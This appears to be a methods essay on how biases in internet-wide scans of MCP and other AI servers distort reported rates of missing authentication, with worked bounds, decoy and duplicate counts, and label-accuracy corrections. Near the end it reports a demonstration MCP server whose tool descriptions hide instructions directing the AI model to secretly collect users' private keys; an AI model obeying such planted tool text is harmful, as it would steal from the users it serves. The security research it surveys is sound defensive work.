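One probe from each of two networks finds more hosts than two probes from the same network. A second probe sent straight after the first adds little, because in over 93% of cases where at least one of the two was lost, both were. The researchers recommend scanning from two or three vantage points, which finds 98–99% of HTTP and HTTPS hosts. The vantage points do not have to be far apart. Scans through three internet providers in one Chicago data centre together found 98.7% of HTTP hosts, about 0.4 percentage points less than a typical set of three vantage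 points.

Researchers with only one network can wait before trying again, which gives an outage time to end. Censys combines the two methods. It scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong, and if a service does not respond to one site, Censys tries from the others over the next 24 hours. It deletes the service's record after 72 hours but keeps checking for up to 60 days.

Waiting before a retry is a drawback when servers come and go quickly, because a server that fails to answer the retry may have shut down. Padilla found that 41.6% of the MCP servers in one run were missing from the next and concluded that they had disappeared. That is probably right for many of them, but a server whose owner had blocked the scanner after the first run would look the same, and an owner who noticed the scanner's test inputs might well block it.

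None of these methods can find a host that doesn't respond to any vantage point. The "ground truth" also omits such hosts, so the 99% in the table is a share of the hosts that responded to at least one vantage point. The calculation leaves out servers on private networks and servers that accept connections only from their company's offices. It also leaves out some servers that many people can reach. Wan and colleagues had no vantage point in China or Russia, where they expected national restrictions to matter more. They would have missed a server that responds only to connections from inside one of those countries, even though any attacker there could reach it.

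### When missing hosts change a percentage

Missing hosts always lower a count, but they change a percentage only if they differ from the other hosts in the property that the researcher is measuring, which means that non-response is correlated with that property. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 reachable servers have no login. If the scanner misses half of the servers with a login and half of those without, it finds only 200 servers with no login, but they are still 40% of the servers it finds.

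| Servers the scan misses | Missed servers without a login | Servers without a login among those found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| 100, similar to the rest | 40 | 360 of 900 | 40% |
| 100, mostly with logins | 10 | 390 of 900 | 43% |
| 400, mostly with logins | 40 | 360 of 600 | 60% |

Two of these scans find 360 servers without a login, yet one reports the correct 40% and the other reports 60%. The error is the product of two quantities:

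error = share of servers missed × (percentage among those found − percentage among those missed)

In the bottom row, the error is 0.4 × (60% − 10%), or 20 points. The error is zero if the missed servers resemble the rest, however many there are. It cannot exceed the share of servers missed, so a scan that misses 3% of servers is wrong by at most three percentage points.

Most global results hold despite the missed hosts, according to Wan and colleagues, and their measurements support this. A typical university vantage point missed 2–3% of web hosts, which could barely change a finding that 40% of the world's web servers have some property. An error of three points would still matter for a flaw found in only 1% of servers. Wan and colleagues also warn about studies of particular countries or industries. A Censys-based study of Bangladesh in 2019 would have missed 43% of the country's HTTP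 hosts, so its results could have been off by as much as 43 points.

### AI components on a few networks

MCP servers may resemble web hosts in Bangladesh more than web hosts worldwide, because one company's decision can affect a large share of them. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 remote servers from two catalogues, the official MCP Registry and Smithery. Of these, 76 (42.5%) were reachable, and 65 of the 76 were on the network of Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for other people's websites.

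The sample exaggerates the concentration, as Sohail partly acknowledges. It includes 150 servers from Smithery and 29 from the official registry, and all 56 Smithery servers that responded share one domain. If those 56 are all on Cloudflare's network, so are nine of the 20 official-registry servers that responded. That is still 45% of a group that has nothing to do with Smithery.

A single block could also have distorted Sohail's results. None of the 56 Smithery servers listed its tools to a caller without credentials, but seven of the 20 others did, or 9% of all 76. If Smithery or Cloudflare had blocked the scanner, the study would have covered only the 20 others and reported 35%. These numbers are small, but the same thing can happen in larger scans. A hosting platform that requires logins by default may also block scanners, so a scan would miss mostly protected servers and overstate the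 share without a login. The error could also go the other way if careless owners tend to use hosting companies that block scanners for unrelated reasons.

Recent evidence on websites suggests that filtering by such companies is common. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) loaded the front pages of 10,000 popular websites from a German data centre, using four automated browser set-ups. They counted a site as blocking if it returned one of three error codes to at least one set-up. By this measure, 37% of the sites on Cloudflare's network blocked, as did 26% on Akamai's, 16% on Amazon's and 5% on Google's. They estimated that 82% of the blocks were due to bot detection.

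One of the four browsers identified itself as automated in its requests, and sites blocked it about twice as often as the others. When the researchers removed this identification and revisited sites that had blocked only this browser, 75% of those that responded let it in. This is a problem for security researchers, because it is good practice for a scanner to identify itself, as Censys's does where possible.

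MCP servers may filter less than popular websites because their normal visitors are programs, but a scanner may not recognise the filtering that does happen. Akamai, for example, mostly returned generic error pages, which look like ordinary faults. The 20,742 candidates that Zhou and colleagues discarded may therefore include live servers that blocked the probe. To be counted, a server also had to answer two scans, first Shodan's or FOFA's and then the researchers' own. If each scan independently missed 5% of servers, the study would miss almost 10%.

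Xu and colleagues scanned for Ollama every day for a year, so they had many chances to find a server that was briefly unreachable. But a lasting block would have stopped every scan from the same addresses, and daily scanning makes a block more likely.

Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies based on automated web browsing, published at leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% did not mention blocking. A simple way to check a scan of AI components for blocking is to probe the same candidates from a second, unrelated network and compare the two percentages. If they differ by more than chance would explain, blocking is probably affecting the result. If they agree, blocking by individual scanner address is unlikely to be a large problem, but servers that answer neither network could still differ from those that respond.

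## Servers that answer but cannot be tested

A server can answer a scanner's first probe and still be impossible to test, usually because the next step needs a login that the researcher does not have. Researchers normally leave such servers out of their percentages, so the denominator includes only servers they could test. This selection by testability tends to exclude well-guarded servers, because a login that keeps attackers out generally keeps researchers out as well.

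People who test other people's live servers have ethical and legal reasons to stop at a login. Zhou and colleagues did not try to get around access controls, and Padilla neither obtained nor tried any credentials. Any scan that researchers run without the owners' cooperation will therefore leave whatever is behind the login untested.

### How 28,715 candidates became 119 tested servers

Zhou and colleagues give an unusually full account of what they excluded. After covering the 40.55% of servers without authentication, they examine in the second half of the paper whether the rest built their logins correctly. They focused on servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each of the 119 they tested.

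With OAuth, the AI application sends the user's browser to a login page. When the user approves, the login service sends a one-time code to the application's return address, and the application exchanges the code for access to the account. The login service therefore must know each application and its return address. Traditionally, a developer registers each application by hand. Many MCP servers instead offer automatic registration (the standard calls it dynamic client registration), which lets an application register itself by sending a request.

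Registering by hand with more than a thousand servers would have taken too long, so the researchers kept only those that advertised automatic registration. They then removed some of these for several other reasons.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (candidates from Shodan and FOFA) | | 28,715 |
| No valid MCP reply | 20,742 | 7,973 |
| No OAuth: no login at all, or a fixed key | 5,545 | 2,428 |
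| No automatic registration advertised | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicate of another server | 387 | 731 |
| Turned out to need no login | 32 | 699 |
| Strict enterprise access controls | 316 | 383 |
| Connection or execution failed | 207 | 176 |
| Registration address did not exist | 50 | 126 |
| Login completed itself without any user | 7 | 119 |

The 40.55% may be slightly too low, because 32 servers that the researchers had classed as protected needed no login. These were about 4% of the 731 distinct servers at that step. If the same share of all 2,428 OAuth servers were misclassified, the figure would rise by only about one percentage point.

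Zhou and colleagues state that their later percentages describe only the 119 servers. They describe the obstacles as objective constraints that no automated or manual method could overcome. That may be true, but even an unavoidable exclusion can distort the result.

The tests required automatic registration, and the most common flaw can occur only on servers that offer it. On 114 of the 119 servers tested (95.8%), a stranger could register an application with any return address. An attacker could register their own address, send a victim a link to the genuine login page, and receive the authorization code when the victim approved. Judging by the scan, the 1,310 servers that did not advertise automatic registration could not have this flaw, so at most 46% of the OAuth servers could have it.

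The researchers selected the 1,118 OAuth servers because they advertised automatic registration, so the fact that all of them advertise it doesn't show how common it is. The researchers overlook this in their discussion, where they write that all 1,118 advertise automatic registration and suggest that developers often adopt it by default.

Every tested server had a flaw, and not all of the flaws involved registration. In 81 servers, the login service let an application skip a check that ties the last step of a login to the program that started it. In 72, the approval page did not show the user where the authorization code would be sent. Of the 119 servers, 102 (85.7%) had at least one of these two flaws.

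### Worst-case bounds

The 580 untested servers could change the result a great deal, but only within limits that anyone can calculate. Each of them either has a flaw or does not. If none does, the share among the 699 is 119 out of 699, or 17%. If all do, it is 100%. These limits are worst-case bounds, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for data with missing answers. For a scan that tests a share *r* of the servers and finds a flaw in a share *p* of those:

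lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *r*, the untested share. Here *r* is 0.17, so they would be 83 percentage points apart whatever the tests had found.

The 119 were not a random sample of the 699, so an ordinary margin of error would be misleading. If they had been, finding a flaw in all of them would be strong evidence that at least 97% of the 699 had one.

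Researchers can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions, which readers can accept or reject. For example, connection failures probably have little to do with login security, so researchers could assume that the 207 servers with failed connections were flawed as often as the tested ones. The lower bound would then rise from 17% to 47%.

Known facts can also narrow the bounds. The 50 servers whose registration address did not exist could not have let a stranger register a false return address, and five of the tested servers did not allow it either. The share of the 699 servers with this flaw is therefore between 16% and 92%.

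The 316 servers behind enterprise access controls are harder to judge. A company that restricts who can log in may also have checked the rest of its login system, in which case 100% is too high. But these attacks trick someone who already has an account, so restricting who can log in does not prevent them. Some of the 316 may have been partly testable, because a registration request does not normally need an account. With a separate denominator for each test, readers could have seen how many.

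Most of the 699 MCP servers probably have at least one flaw, judging by a 2022 study that Zhou and colleagues cite. In that study, Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen tested 100 ordinary OAuth providers and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. The flaws in the MCP servers may not be serious, though, since a server with any one of nine types counts as flawed.

### Detection rules that fix the answer in advance

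Zhou and colleagues excluded most OAuth servers at the testing stage and published the numbers. Other scans exclude servers earlier, when the scanner identifies MCP servers, and the researchers do not report how many they excluded. If that identification depends on the property they want to measure, the scan selects on the outcome.

Suppose 1,000 MCP servers are reachable and 400 of them have no login. Of the other 600, 500 reject clients without credentials at the first message. Another 60 complete the opening handshake and list their tools, but require credentials to use them. The last 40 complete the handshake but do not list their tools.

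| Rule for counting a server | Servers counted | Without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answers, even by refusing | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| It completes the handshake | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| It lists its tools | 460 | 400 | 87% |

A researcher who uses the last rule, and also treats an openly listed tool as proof that a server has no authentication, will report that 460 out of 460 servers have none. The result would still be 100% if only ten of the 1,000 servers had no authentication.

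Goldberg's scan for Knostic, which found that all 119 servers it checked were open, came close to this. (The number matches Zhou and colleagues' by coincidence.) Knostic says its script accepted a server only if it answered the handshake with a result rather than an error, so the script discarded servers that refused strangers along with ordinary websites. Only a server that completed the handshake and then withheld its tools could have lowered the 100% figure.

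Censys acknowledges a similar limit at the end of its report, saying that its scanner could not have enumerated the servers as it did if they had properly used MCP's OAuth login. All 12,520 services in the count completed a handshake without requiring a login, so the total cannot be used to calculate the share of servers that lack logins. Of these services, 1,141 advertised no tools, data or prompts. Some may reveal them only after a login, but an empty test server would look the same. Censys adds that a publicly listed tool may still need a personal token to work.

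Other companies publish only the number of open servers. In *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, written for the security company Bitsight, Cruz reports roughly 1,000 exposed servers, meaning servers that are reachable and have no authorisation. TrendAI's *MCP Security* similarly reports 492. These counts are sound, but readers cannot tell from them whether most servers are open.

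Designers can build a scanner to record refusals. Web servers have a standard reply, code 401, for callers who need to log in. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires MCP servers to give applications the login location, either in that reply or at a standard address on the site. OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide for developers who connect servers to ChatGPT, calls for the same kind of reply. A scanner that receives it at a typical MCP address can record a probable MCP server that requires a login, without trying to get past the login. This method will miss some servers, because the requirement dates only from June 2025 and a server that uses a fixed key may have no login service to point to.

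Zhou and colleagues' probe could record protected servers, and 4,740 of the 7,973 it recorded required a key or an OAuth login. But it kept a server only if the reply was valid in MCP's own message format, so a server that refused with a plain 401 page would have been among the 20,742 discarded candidates. If every discarded candidate had been a protected MCP server, the share without authentication would fall from 40.55% to 11%. Most were probably not MCP servers, so the true share is likely to be much closer to 40%, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many replied with a 401.

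### How 91.8% of a sample came to lack OAuth

Padilla did not test servers that returned authentication errors, and a server that uses OAuth in the usual way returns such an error to an unauthenticated client. This selection largely explains why most of the 414 tested servers (380, or 91.8%) had no OAuth.

More surprisingly, 34 servers with OAuth got through. They may use a design described in Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers*, in which anyone can connect, list the tools and use the public ones. The server requires a login only when somebody calls a protected tool. For example, a shop could let any agent browse its catalogue but require a login to see past orders.

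Padilla then calls the 91.8% a rate of "unauthenticated servers", although only 23% of the servers in the third scanning run let callers use tools without credentials. Padilla notes beside that count that it differs from the absence of OAuth. According to the paper's ethics section, testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement, but if that were literally true, the rate of unauthenticated servers would be 100% by design.

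Padilla also left 226 of the 640 confirmed servers untested. Some rejected every test, some sent malformed replies and others had gone offline. The resulting bias can be bounded for these 640 servers, although Padilla says it cannot. The share without OAuth would be 59% (380 of 640) if all 226 used it and 95% (606 of 640) if none did.

A similar calculation is not possible for the servers that returned authentication errors, because Padilla does not say how many there were. If they were included, the share of servers without OAuth could be far below 59%.

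### What "no authentication" means in each scan

How a scan defines authentication can change the reported rate as much as the denominator can. Moth's *Someone Scanned Every AI Agent Server in the Official Registry* describes an audit of 518 servers. About 20% checked callers at the MCP level, roughly 38% let anyone list their tools but required a key for the service behind them, and 41% (214 servers) had no check anywhere. The Vibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, a first-person account of the audit, reports that 156 of the 214 offered tools that anyone could call.

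A report could therefore cite any of three figures from the same audit. About 79% of the servers list their tools to strangers, 41% have no authentication at any level, and 30% let strangers use a tool.

The audit is a useful illustration but weak evidence. Moth describes the 518 servers as the whole official registry, whereas The Vibeish says they came from the registry and the "broader ecosystem". Two other posts seem to report on the same scanner at different times. In *The Three-Layer MCP Security Stack*, kai_security_ai reports that 205 of 535 servers (38%) lacked authentication. In *I Scanned 706 MCP Servers*, Kai (Beget) reports 30% of 706, or about 212. Kai, a self-described autonomous AI security researcher, sells detailed scan reports for $49.

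If these are successive results from one scanner, the number of open servers barely changed while the total grew by 188. The fall from 41% to 30% would then come almost entirely from adding protected servers to the list, and would not show that any owner had started requiring a login.

Cyber Craft's *State of MCP Security* covers the official registry and reports refusals. Of 9,538 entries, 1,529 were listed as answering over HTTP. When the company tried to connect, 105 servers accepted the connection and about 800 refused it with an authentication or "forbidden" code. About 200 no longer existed and about 100 failed in other ways, which leaves more than 300 unexplained.

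Cyber Craft, which runs a trust-scoring service for MCP servers, scored only the 105 it could access. It rated none of them dangerous and called the public ecosystem "surprisingly healthy". Its selection was much like Padilla's, but it reached the opposite conclusion because it looked for signs of malicious or careless design and did not treat open access as a serious fault.

Of the roughly 905 servers that either let the company in or refused, 12% were open to strangers. Worst-case bounds, which exclude dead entries and allow for every failure and unexplained case, run from about 8% to 40%. Some refusals may have come from firewalls that block scanners, which would hide any open servers behind them.

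Bloomberry (2026) searched the domains of two million companies for hostnames beginning with "mcp." and had found 1,412 servers by February 2026. Among those whose login method it could determine, 38.7% let anyone connect and list every tool. Bloomberry could recognise some protected servers, since it also reports which login providers they use, but it does not report how many of the 1,412 it classified. If it classified half, the share of open servers among all 1,412 could be from 19% to 69%.

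| Scan | Who could enter the denominator | Meaning of "no authentication" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | servers on Shodan or FOFA that sent a valid MCP reply, with or without a login | tools exposed without credentials | 40.55% of 7,973 |
| Goldberg | servers that completed a handshake without credentials | lists its tools | 100% of 119 |
| Padilla, all runs | servers that completed a handshake without credentials and accepted tests | no OAuth, even if a key is needed | 91.8% of 414 |
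| Padilla, third run | servers that completed a handshake without credentials | tools usable without credentials | 23% of 464 |
| The Vibeish | servers from the official registry and elsewhere | no check at any level | 41% of 518 |
| Cyber Craft | registry entries that either let the scanner in or refused it | lets the scanner in | 12% of about 905 |
| Bloomberry | company servers whose login method it could determine | lists its tools | 38.7% of an unpublished number |

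The rates from Zhou and colleagues and Bloomberry are the most comparable. Both scans could record servers that require a login, both tested whether the tools were openly accessible, and they started from different candidate lists. Their agreement modestly supports the view that around two in five identifiable MCP servers on the public internet show their tools without requiring a login. The 41% in the table adds little because it uses a stricter definition, and the same audit gives 79% under the looser one.

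Cyber Craft's 12% suggests that servers in the official registry may be better protected than the rest, but Sohail's much smaller scan found that seven of the 20 registry servers it reached listed their tools without credentials. The difference could come from the small sample, the dates of the scans or how each scanner treated refusals. Readers would need separate counts of the servers that let the scanner in, refused it, failed or had disappeared to tell these explanations apart. Only Cyber Craft, among the scans in the table, publishes all four counts, and its rounded figures do not add up to its total.

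## Decoys, duplicates, demonstrations and faulty tests

A scan can also count things that do not belong in its total or mislabel things that do. Censys found 18 hosts running a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server". It offered what looked like a company's production database settings and many API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in to other services. None of the data seemed genuine, and Censys judged the server most likely a decoy or a fabricated test. A researcher relying only on its name and contents would have reported a serious leak on 18 hosts.

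### Decoys

A decoy has to look vulnerable to attract attackers, so it usually adds to a count of insecure systems.

The most careful measurements of how many decoys end up in scan data concern industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, water supplies and factories. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) searched Censys's records for machines that had completed an exchange in any of 17 industrial protocols. In April 2024 there were about 140,000, of which 20,342 (15%) were suspected decoys. By January 2025 the total was about 150,000 and the suspected share was 25%.

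The share of suspected decoys varied greatly between protocols. It was about 8% for Modbus, the most common, and 92% for ProConOS, which ran on 41 apparently real machines and 476 suspected decoys. A count of exposed ProConOS systems that included the decoys would be more than twelve times the number of apparently real machines. Counts of rare software are especially prone to this error because some decoy programs imitate many protocols at once, so a few hundred decoys can outnumber the real systems.

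The researchers sorted hosts by several signs:

| Sign | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Matches a known decoy program, for example by using its default serial number | Decoy, high confidence |
| Address belongs to a hosting company | Decoy, medium confidence |
| More than 30 open ports | Decoy, medium confidence |
| Both 11 to 30 open ports and an academic network | Decoy, medium confidence |
| Only one of those two weaker signs | Decoy, low confidence |

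An industrial controller that appears in a data centre or has dozens of open ports may be a decoy, because factories seldom keep their controllers in data centres and a controller has little use for that many ports. When the researchers installed one popular decoy package as a test, it opened 64,527 ports.

Only 1,713 hosts matched a known decoy program, so most of the 15% rests on indirect signs. Without the low-confidence cases, the share falls to just under 10%. The checks that Mladenov and colleagues ran are encouraging, but they mostly show that the method catches decoys somebody can already identify. The method recognised both decoys they had set up, and a Dutch network operator confirmed that four suspected decoys belonged to security researchers. Among 1,612 known decoys of fuel-tank gauges, the indirect signs alone would have caught 99.8%. A well-made decoy on an ordinary office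 connection would still pass as real.

Earlier studies of industrial systems reported far fewer decoys, at 0.1% in 2016, 1% in 2017 and 8% in 2020. People may have set up more decoys since then, but the studies also used different methods. The 2017 study relied on a score from Shodan to identify decoys. When Mladenov and colleagues tried that score on their own decoys, they got only error messages.

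Their method would not work unchanged on AI components. Real MCP servers normally run in data centres, and Censys found 22.4% of them on Amazon's networks alone, so the rule about hosting companies would misclassify a large share of genuine servers as decoys. Two other signs of a decoy may still help: the number of open ports, and identical fake data on many hosts, which is how "prod-corp-mcp-server" stands out.

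Censys does not estimate what share of MCP servers are decoys, though it suspected that about half of Ollama servers were. If 15% of the 7,973 servers that Zhou and colleagues found were decoys, all without a login, the share of real servers without authentication would be 30%, not the measured 40.55%. If 25% were decoys, it would be 21%. Excluding decoys that ask for a password to record what attackers try would raise the share instead.

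Whether to remove decoys depends on the question. *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how accurately scanners detect known flaws, kept decoys and treated them as correct detections. That was reasonable, since a decoy responds like a vulnerable system. But counting decoys would be an error in an estimate of how many companies are at risk.

### Duplicates and the choice of unit

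Censys also looked for duplicate MCP services by fingerprinting each service from the names of its tools. Of the 12,520 services, 6,043 (48.3%) had a unique set of tools, 5,336 (42.6%) shared their set with at least one other service, and the remaining 9.1% advertised no tools. Censys does not report how many different sets the duplicates represent, but each shared set must belong to at least two services, so there are between about 6,000 and 8,700 distinct sets.

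Duplicates occur mainly because many people have installed the same program or one operator is running many copies of it. Censys found two or more MCP services on 1,871 addresses, including one with 177 and another with 141. It thinks the addresses with the most services are gateways, which pass traffic to many servers behind them.

The choice of what to count can change a percentage a great deal. Suppose that a scan finds 1,000 services:

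- One company runs 300 copies of a server on ten addresses, all without a login.
- A hundred people have each installed the same free program on an address of their own, also without a login.
- The other 600 services are all different, each with its own owner and address, and 180 of them have no login.

| What the researcher counts | Total | Without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |
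| Addresses | 710 | 290 | 41% |
| Operators | 701 | 281 | 40% |
| Distinct tool sets | 602 | 182 | 30% |

Each of these percentages suits a different purpose. Services are the right unit for estimating how many targets an attacker could find. An insurer would rather count operators, since a single decision by one company left 300 services open. Counting distinct tool sets comes closest to measuring how often developers build a server without a login, which the maintainers of MCP might want to know.

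Operators are the hardest to count from outside. The registered owner of a cloud address is usually the cloud company, and a fingerprint cannot show whether two identical services belong to the same customer. Fingerprinting can also wrongly match two unrelated programs that use the same few tool names, or count a copy of a program as distinct because its operator renamed one tool.

A single family of copies may account for almost all of one Censys category. Censys reports 322 services under "Civic & Government" and cites them as evidence that MCP has spread to sectors with sensitive data. It also describes 319 services with an identical set of tools, each named after a local telephone area code, under the banner "Civic Agent Network". If Censys put all 319 in the civic category, only three of the 322 services came from anywhere else, and the figure reflects one project rather than a trend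 among public bodies.

Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates by address and port, but this missed some. Of the 1,118 OAuth servers they examined by hand, 387 (35%) were still duplicates, for example because a domain name and an IP address led to the same server. They did not apply this closer check to the full list of 7,973 servers. The servers without a login may include just as many duplicates, or far fewer, so the 40.55% figure could be too high or too low.

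Search engines can add duplicates as well. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that over a third of the records in FOFA, one of the two engines that Zhou and colleagues used, repeat an address and port already listed there. FOFA reported 3.1 billion services, but only about 403 million remained after they allowed for duplicates and out-of-date records. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by removing repeated address and port pairs, but totals quoted from an engine's results page can still include duplicates.

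### Tests and demonstrations

Many real servers do nothing important. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled servers that exposed tools without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data. The exception was the customer-records server, whose owner had left out the login by mistake.

This is probably the most useful observation in the study for judging risk, but Zhou and colleagues do not say how many servers they examined, so readers cannot estimate how many of the 3,233 open servers hold real data. If they had examined 50 and found one with real data, the 95% confidence interval for the total would run from about two servers to about 340. They plan to examine more servers.

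The 40.55% correctly includes demonstration servers without a login. Including them is an error only when somebody presents the figure as the share of businesses exposing their data. Demonstration servers can also be a security risk. Censys notes that a hobby server that runs commands for strangers could end up in a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

Demonstrations can also mislead a scanner that looks for malicious software. Censys found a server in China named "Complete-Malicious-MCP-Server", whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions for the AI model. One directs the model to secretly collect the user's private keys. Censys concluded that somebody had built the server as an example of what a malicious one could look like. An automated count of malicious servers would probably include it.

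A researcher could estimate the share of demonstrations by drawing, say, 200 open servers at random and sorting them by hand. If 5% held real business data, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Tool names often do not show whether a server is a demonstration, so the researcher would have to query strangers' databases to find out, which raises an ethical problem.

### Labels based on a version number

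Scanning companies also label servers as having specific known vulnerabilities, and they do this in two ways. The easier way is to read the banner, the text a service sends to anyone who connects, which often includes its name and version. If that version has a known flaw, the company attaches the label. The other way is to send a harmless request that produces a particular response only if the flaw is present. Huang and colleagues call this payload-based detection.

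Inferring a vulnerability from a service's banner is far more common than testing for it. When Huang and colleagues examined Shodan, it tracked 8,237 vulnerabilities but tested for only 38. It inferred the other 8,199 from banners and marked those labels "unverified".

To check the labels, Huang and colleagues collected 104,930 combinations of address and port that Shodan had recently labelled with at least one of 37 vulnerabilities. Between 28 July and 17 August 2024, they tested each combination five times for all 37 using Nuclei, an open-source tool with a separate test script for each vulnerability. They discarded results that changed between runs, since the owner might have fixed the system, and compared the rest with Shodan's labels for the same three weeks.

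For 18 of the 21 vulnerabilities with banner-based labels, Nuclei tests contradicted more than 95% of those labels. Huang and colleagues conclude that such labels are almost all false positives. A banner can mislead because some suppliers fix a flaw in an old version without changing the version number (backporting). The flaw may also exist only under certain settings, or the database that links versions to flaws may contain mistakes.

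The payload-based labels, by contrast, missed many vulnerable systems. Nuclei confirmed at least 90% of Shodan's labels for 11 of 17 vulnerabilities, but for 10 of the 17 it found between 2 and 36 times as many vulnerable systems as Shodan had. Small changes to a test can also make a large difference. Adding one web path to a single Nuclei script revealed 200 more vulnerable hosts.

These results measure disagreement between two tools, and Nuclei could be wrong. A firewall might block its request and make a vulnerable system look safe. However, Shodan's own data also give reason to doubt its banners. Shodan used both methods for two vulnerabilities, and no system appeared in both sets of results.

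Huang and colleagues also ran a trial on 43 small installations that they set up themselves, 19 with a flaw and 24 without. They left these online for a week and ran Nuclei on local copies. The table leaves out systems for which a scanner gave no result and covers only the flaws that each service tracked.

| | Nuclei | Shodan | ONYPHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems labelled correctly | 15 of 19 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
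| Sound systems labelled correctly | 24 of 24 | 16 of 18 | 4 of 5 |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 75% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 86% | 80% |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of flawed systems that a test flags. Specificity is the share of sound systems that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged systems that are flawed.

Nuclei's four misses all came from two broken test scripts, and it caught every flaw for which it had a working script. The 79% therefore reflects how often volunteers' scripts are broken more than how well a working script performs.

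Shodan's 86% precision in the trial seems to conflict with the finding that over 95% of its banner-based labels were wrong. Part of the gap arises because the trial covered both kinds of label, but the mix of systems probably explains more of it. Only four of the 24 sound installations had the same version number as a flawed one, and both of Shodan's false alarms were among those four. Such installations may be much more common on the internet. A test's precision in a laboratory poorly predicts its precision elsewhere unless the laboratory has a similar mix of systems.

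The claim that three in four exposed n8n servers run a release with a critical flaw also rests on version numbers. It may well be accurate about releases, but Huang and colleagues' results are a reason not to read it as the share of servers that an attacker could break into.

### Correcting for a test's errors

Researchers who know a test's sensitivity and specificity can correct a percentage for its mistakes. A test flags two groups of systems, namely the flawed ones that it catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake:

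observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the usual correction for misclassification:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a scan flags 10% of servers, and the test has Nuclei's sensitivity of 0.79 and an assumed specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.79 + 0.95 − 1), or 6.8%. Out of 1,000 servers, 68 would have the flaw. The test would catch 53 of them and wrongly flag 47 servers without it, so almost half of the 100 flagged servers would be false alarms.

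The assumed specificity matters a great deal when the flaw is rare:

| Specificity | True rate if the scan flags 10% | True rate if the scan flags 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.7% | 51% |
| 95% | 6.8% | 47% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% |

With a specificity of 90%, false alarms alone could produce the 10%. Huang and colleagues' trial cannot rule this out, because getting 24 out of 24 sound systems right is consistent with a true specificity as low as about 88%. The corrected figures in the second column vary much less, and all are above 40%, because missed flaws outnumber false alarms when a flaw is common. A finding that two in five servers have some weakness will therefore usually be right even if the test is mediocre, but a finding that 1% do may not be.

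Most studies of AI components don't report these error rates. Padilla, for example, describes measuring the precision and recall of the tests as ongoing work, so readers cannot correct that study's vulnerability rates for test errors. In Zhou and colleagues' study, two researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen servers from the 7,973 and found that 99 were genuine MCP servers. That makes it unlikely that more than about 5% of the list is something else, but the review did not check whether the authentication labels are right.

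A simpler correction needs only precision, the share of flagged items that are real. If a researcher checks a random sample of flagged items by hand and finds that 70% are real, then about 70% of all the flagged items should be real. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) applied this correction to the official MCP Registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026, more than twice the figure that gentic.news gave for May. Kraishan obtained the source code of 14,353 servers, searched it for patterns associated with security flaws, and judged 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 42 from each of seven types of flaw.

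| Type of flaw | Share of servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Software dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| User input that could run as a command | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |

The share of servers with any high-severity finding fell from 11.14% to roughly 7.6%. The scanner had overstated command injection (the third row) by a factor of six, while the figure for unfixed dependencies barely changed. Command injection is hard to recognise from a pattern because the danger depends on what the program later does with the input, whereas an unfixed dependency is visible in a single line.

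Kraishan concludes that published rates from different scanners are not comparable unless the researchers measured precision, and that the rates may differ as much because of the detectors as because of the servers. This seems right, but one person labelled all the findings, so the precision figures depend on that person's judgement.

Precision also doesn't measure how many flaws a scanner misses. Kraishan inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, found a real problem in two, and describes this miss rate as small. But if the 120 were typical, the scanner missed a problem in about 4,000 of the 248,817 files it covered. That is nearly as many as its 4,719 findings, a good part of which were false alarms. The sample is so small that the number of files with missed problems could be anywhere from about 1,200 to over 14,000. Kraishan rightly presents the corrected shares as lower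 bounds, but the true shares could be much higher.

### Labels based on a tool's name

Censys sorted MCP services into categories by matching their tool names against a large set of text patterns, and it acknowledges that this only infers what the servers do. The results depend heavily on how broad the patterns are. Censys put 687 services in its "system control" category, but only about 90 servers offered a tool whose name plainly meant "run a command". The categories together cover fewer than half of the 12,520 services, even with some services counted more than once. A small category may therefore mean that few such servers exist, or that their developers chose names the patterns did not match.

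Automated security scanners can make a similar mistake. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) compares a new scanner for MCP servers with two existing ones, on servers with and without known flaws. One existing scanner, from Cisco, has a language model judge each tool by its description instead of its code, and it labelled tools unsafe simply because they were powerful. The other, MCPSafetyScanner, often treated ordinary abilities such as reading files as signs of compromise.

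A file manager needs a tool that deletes files, even though such a tool is dangerous if the wrong person can call it. A tool's description gives its purpose, but usually not who can call it or whether the code checks its input. VIPER-MCP traces how data moves through the code, then tries to confirm each suspected flaw on a running copy. It produced no false positives on the sound servers in a comparison its developers chose, though an independent test could give worse results. Testing a suspected flaw on a running program still clearly provides better evidence than a description.

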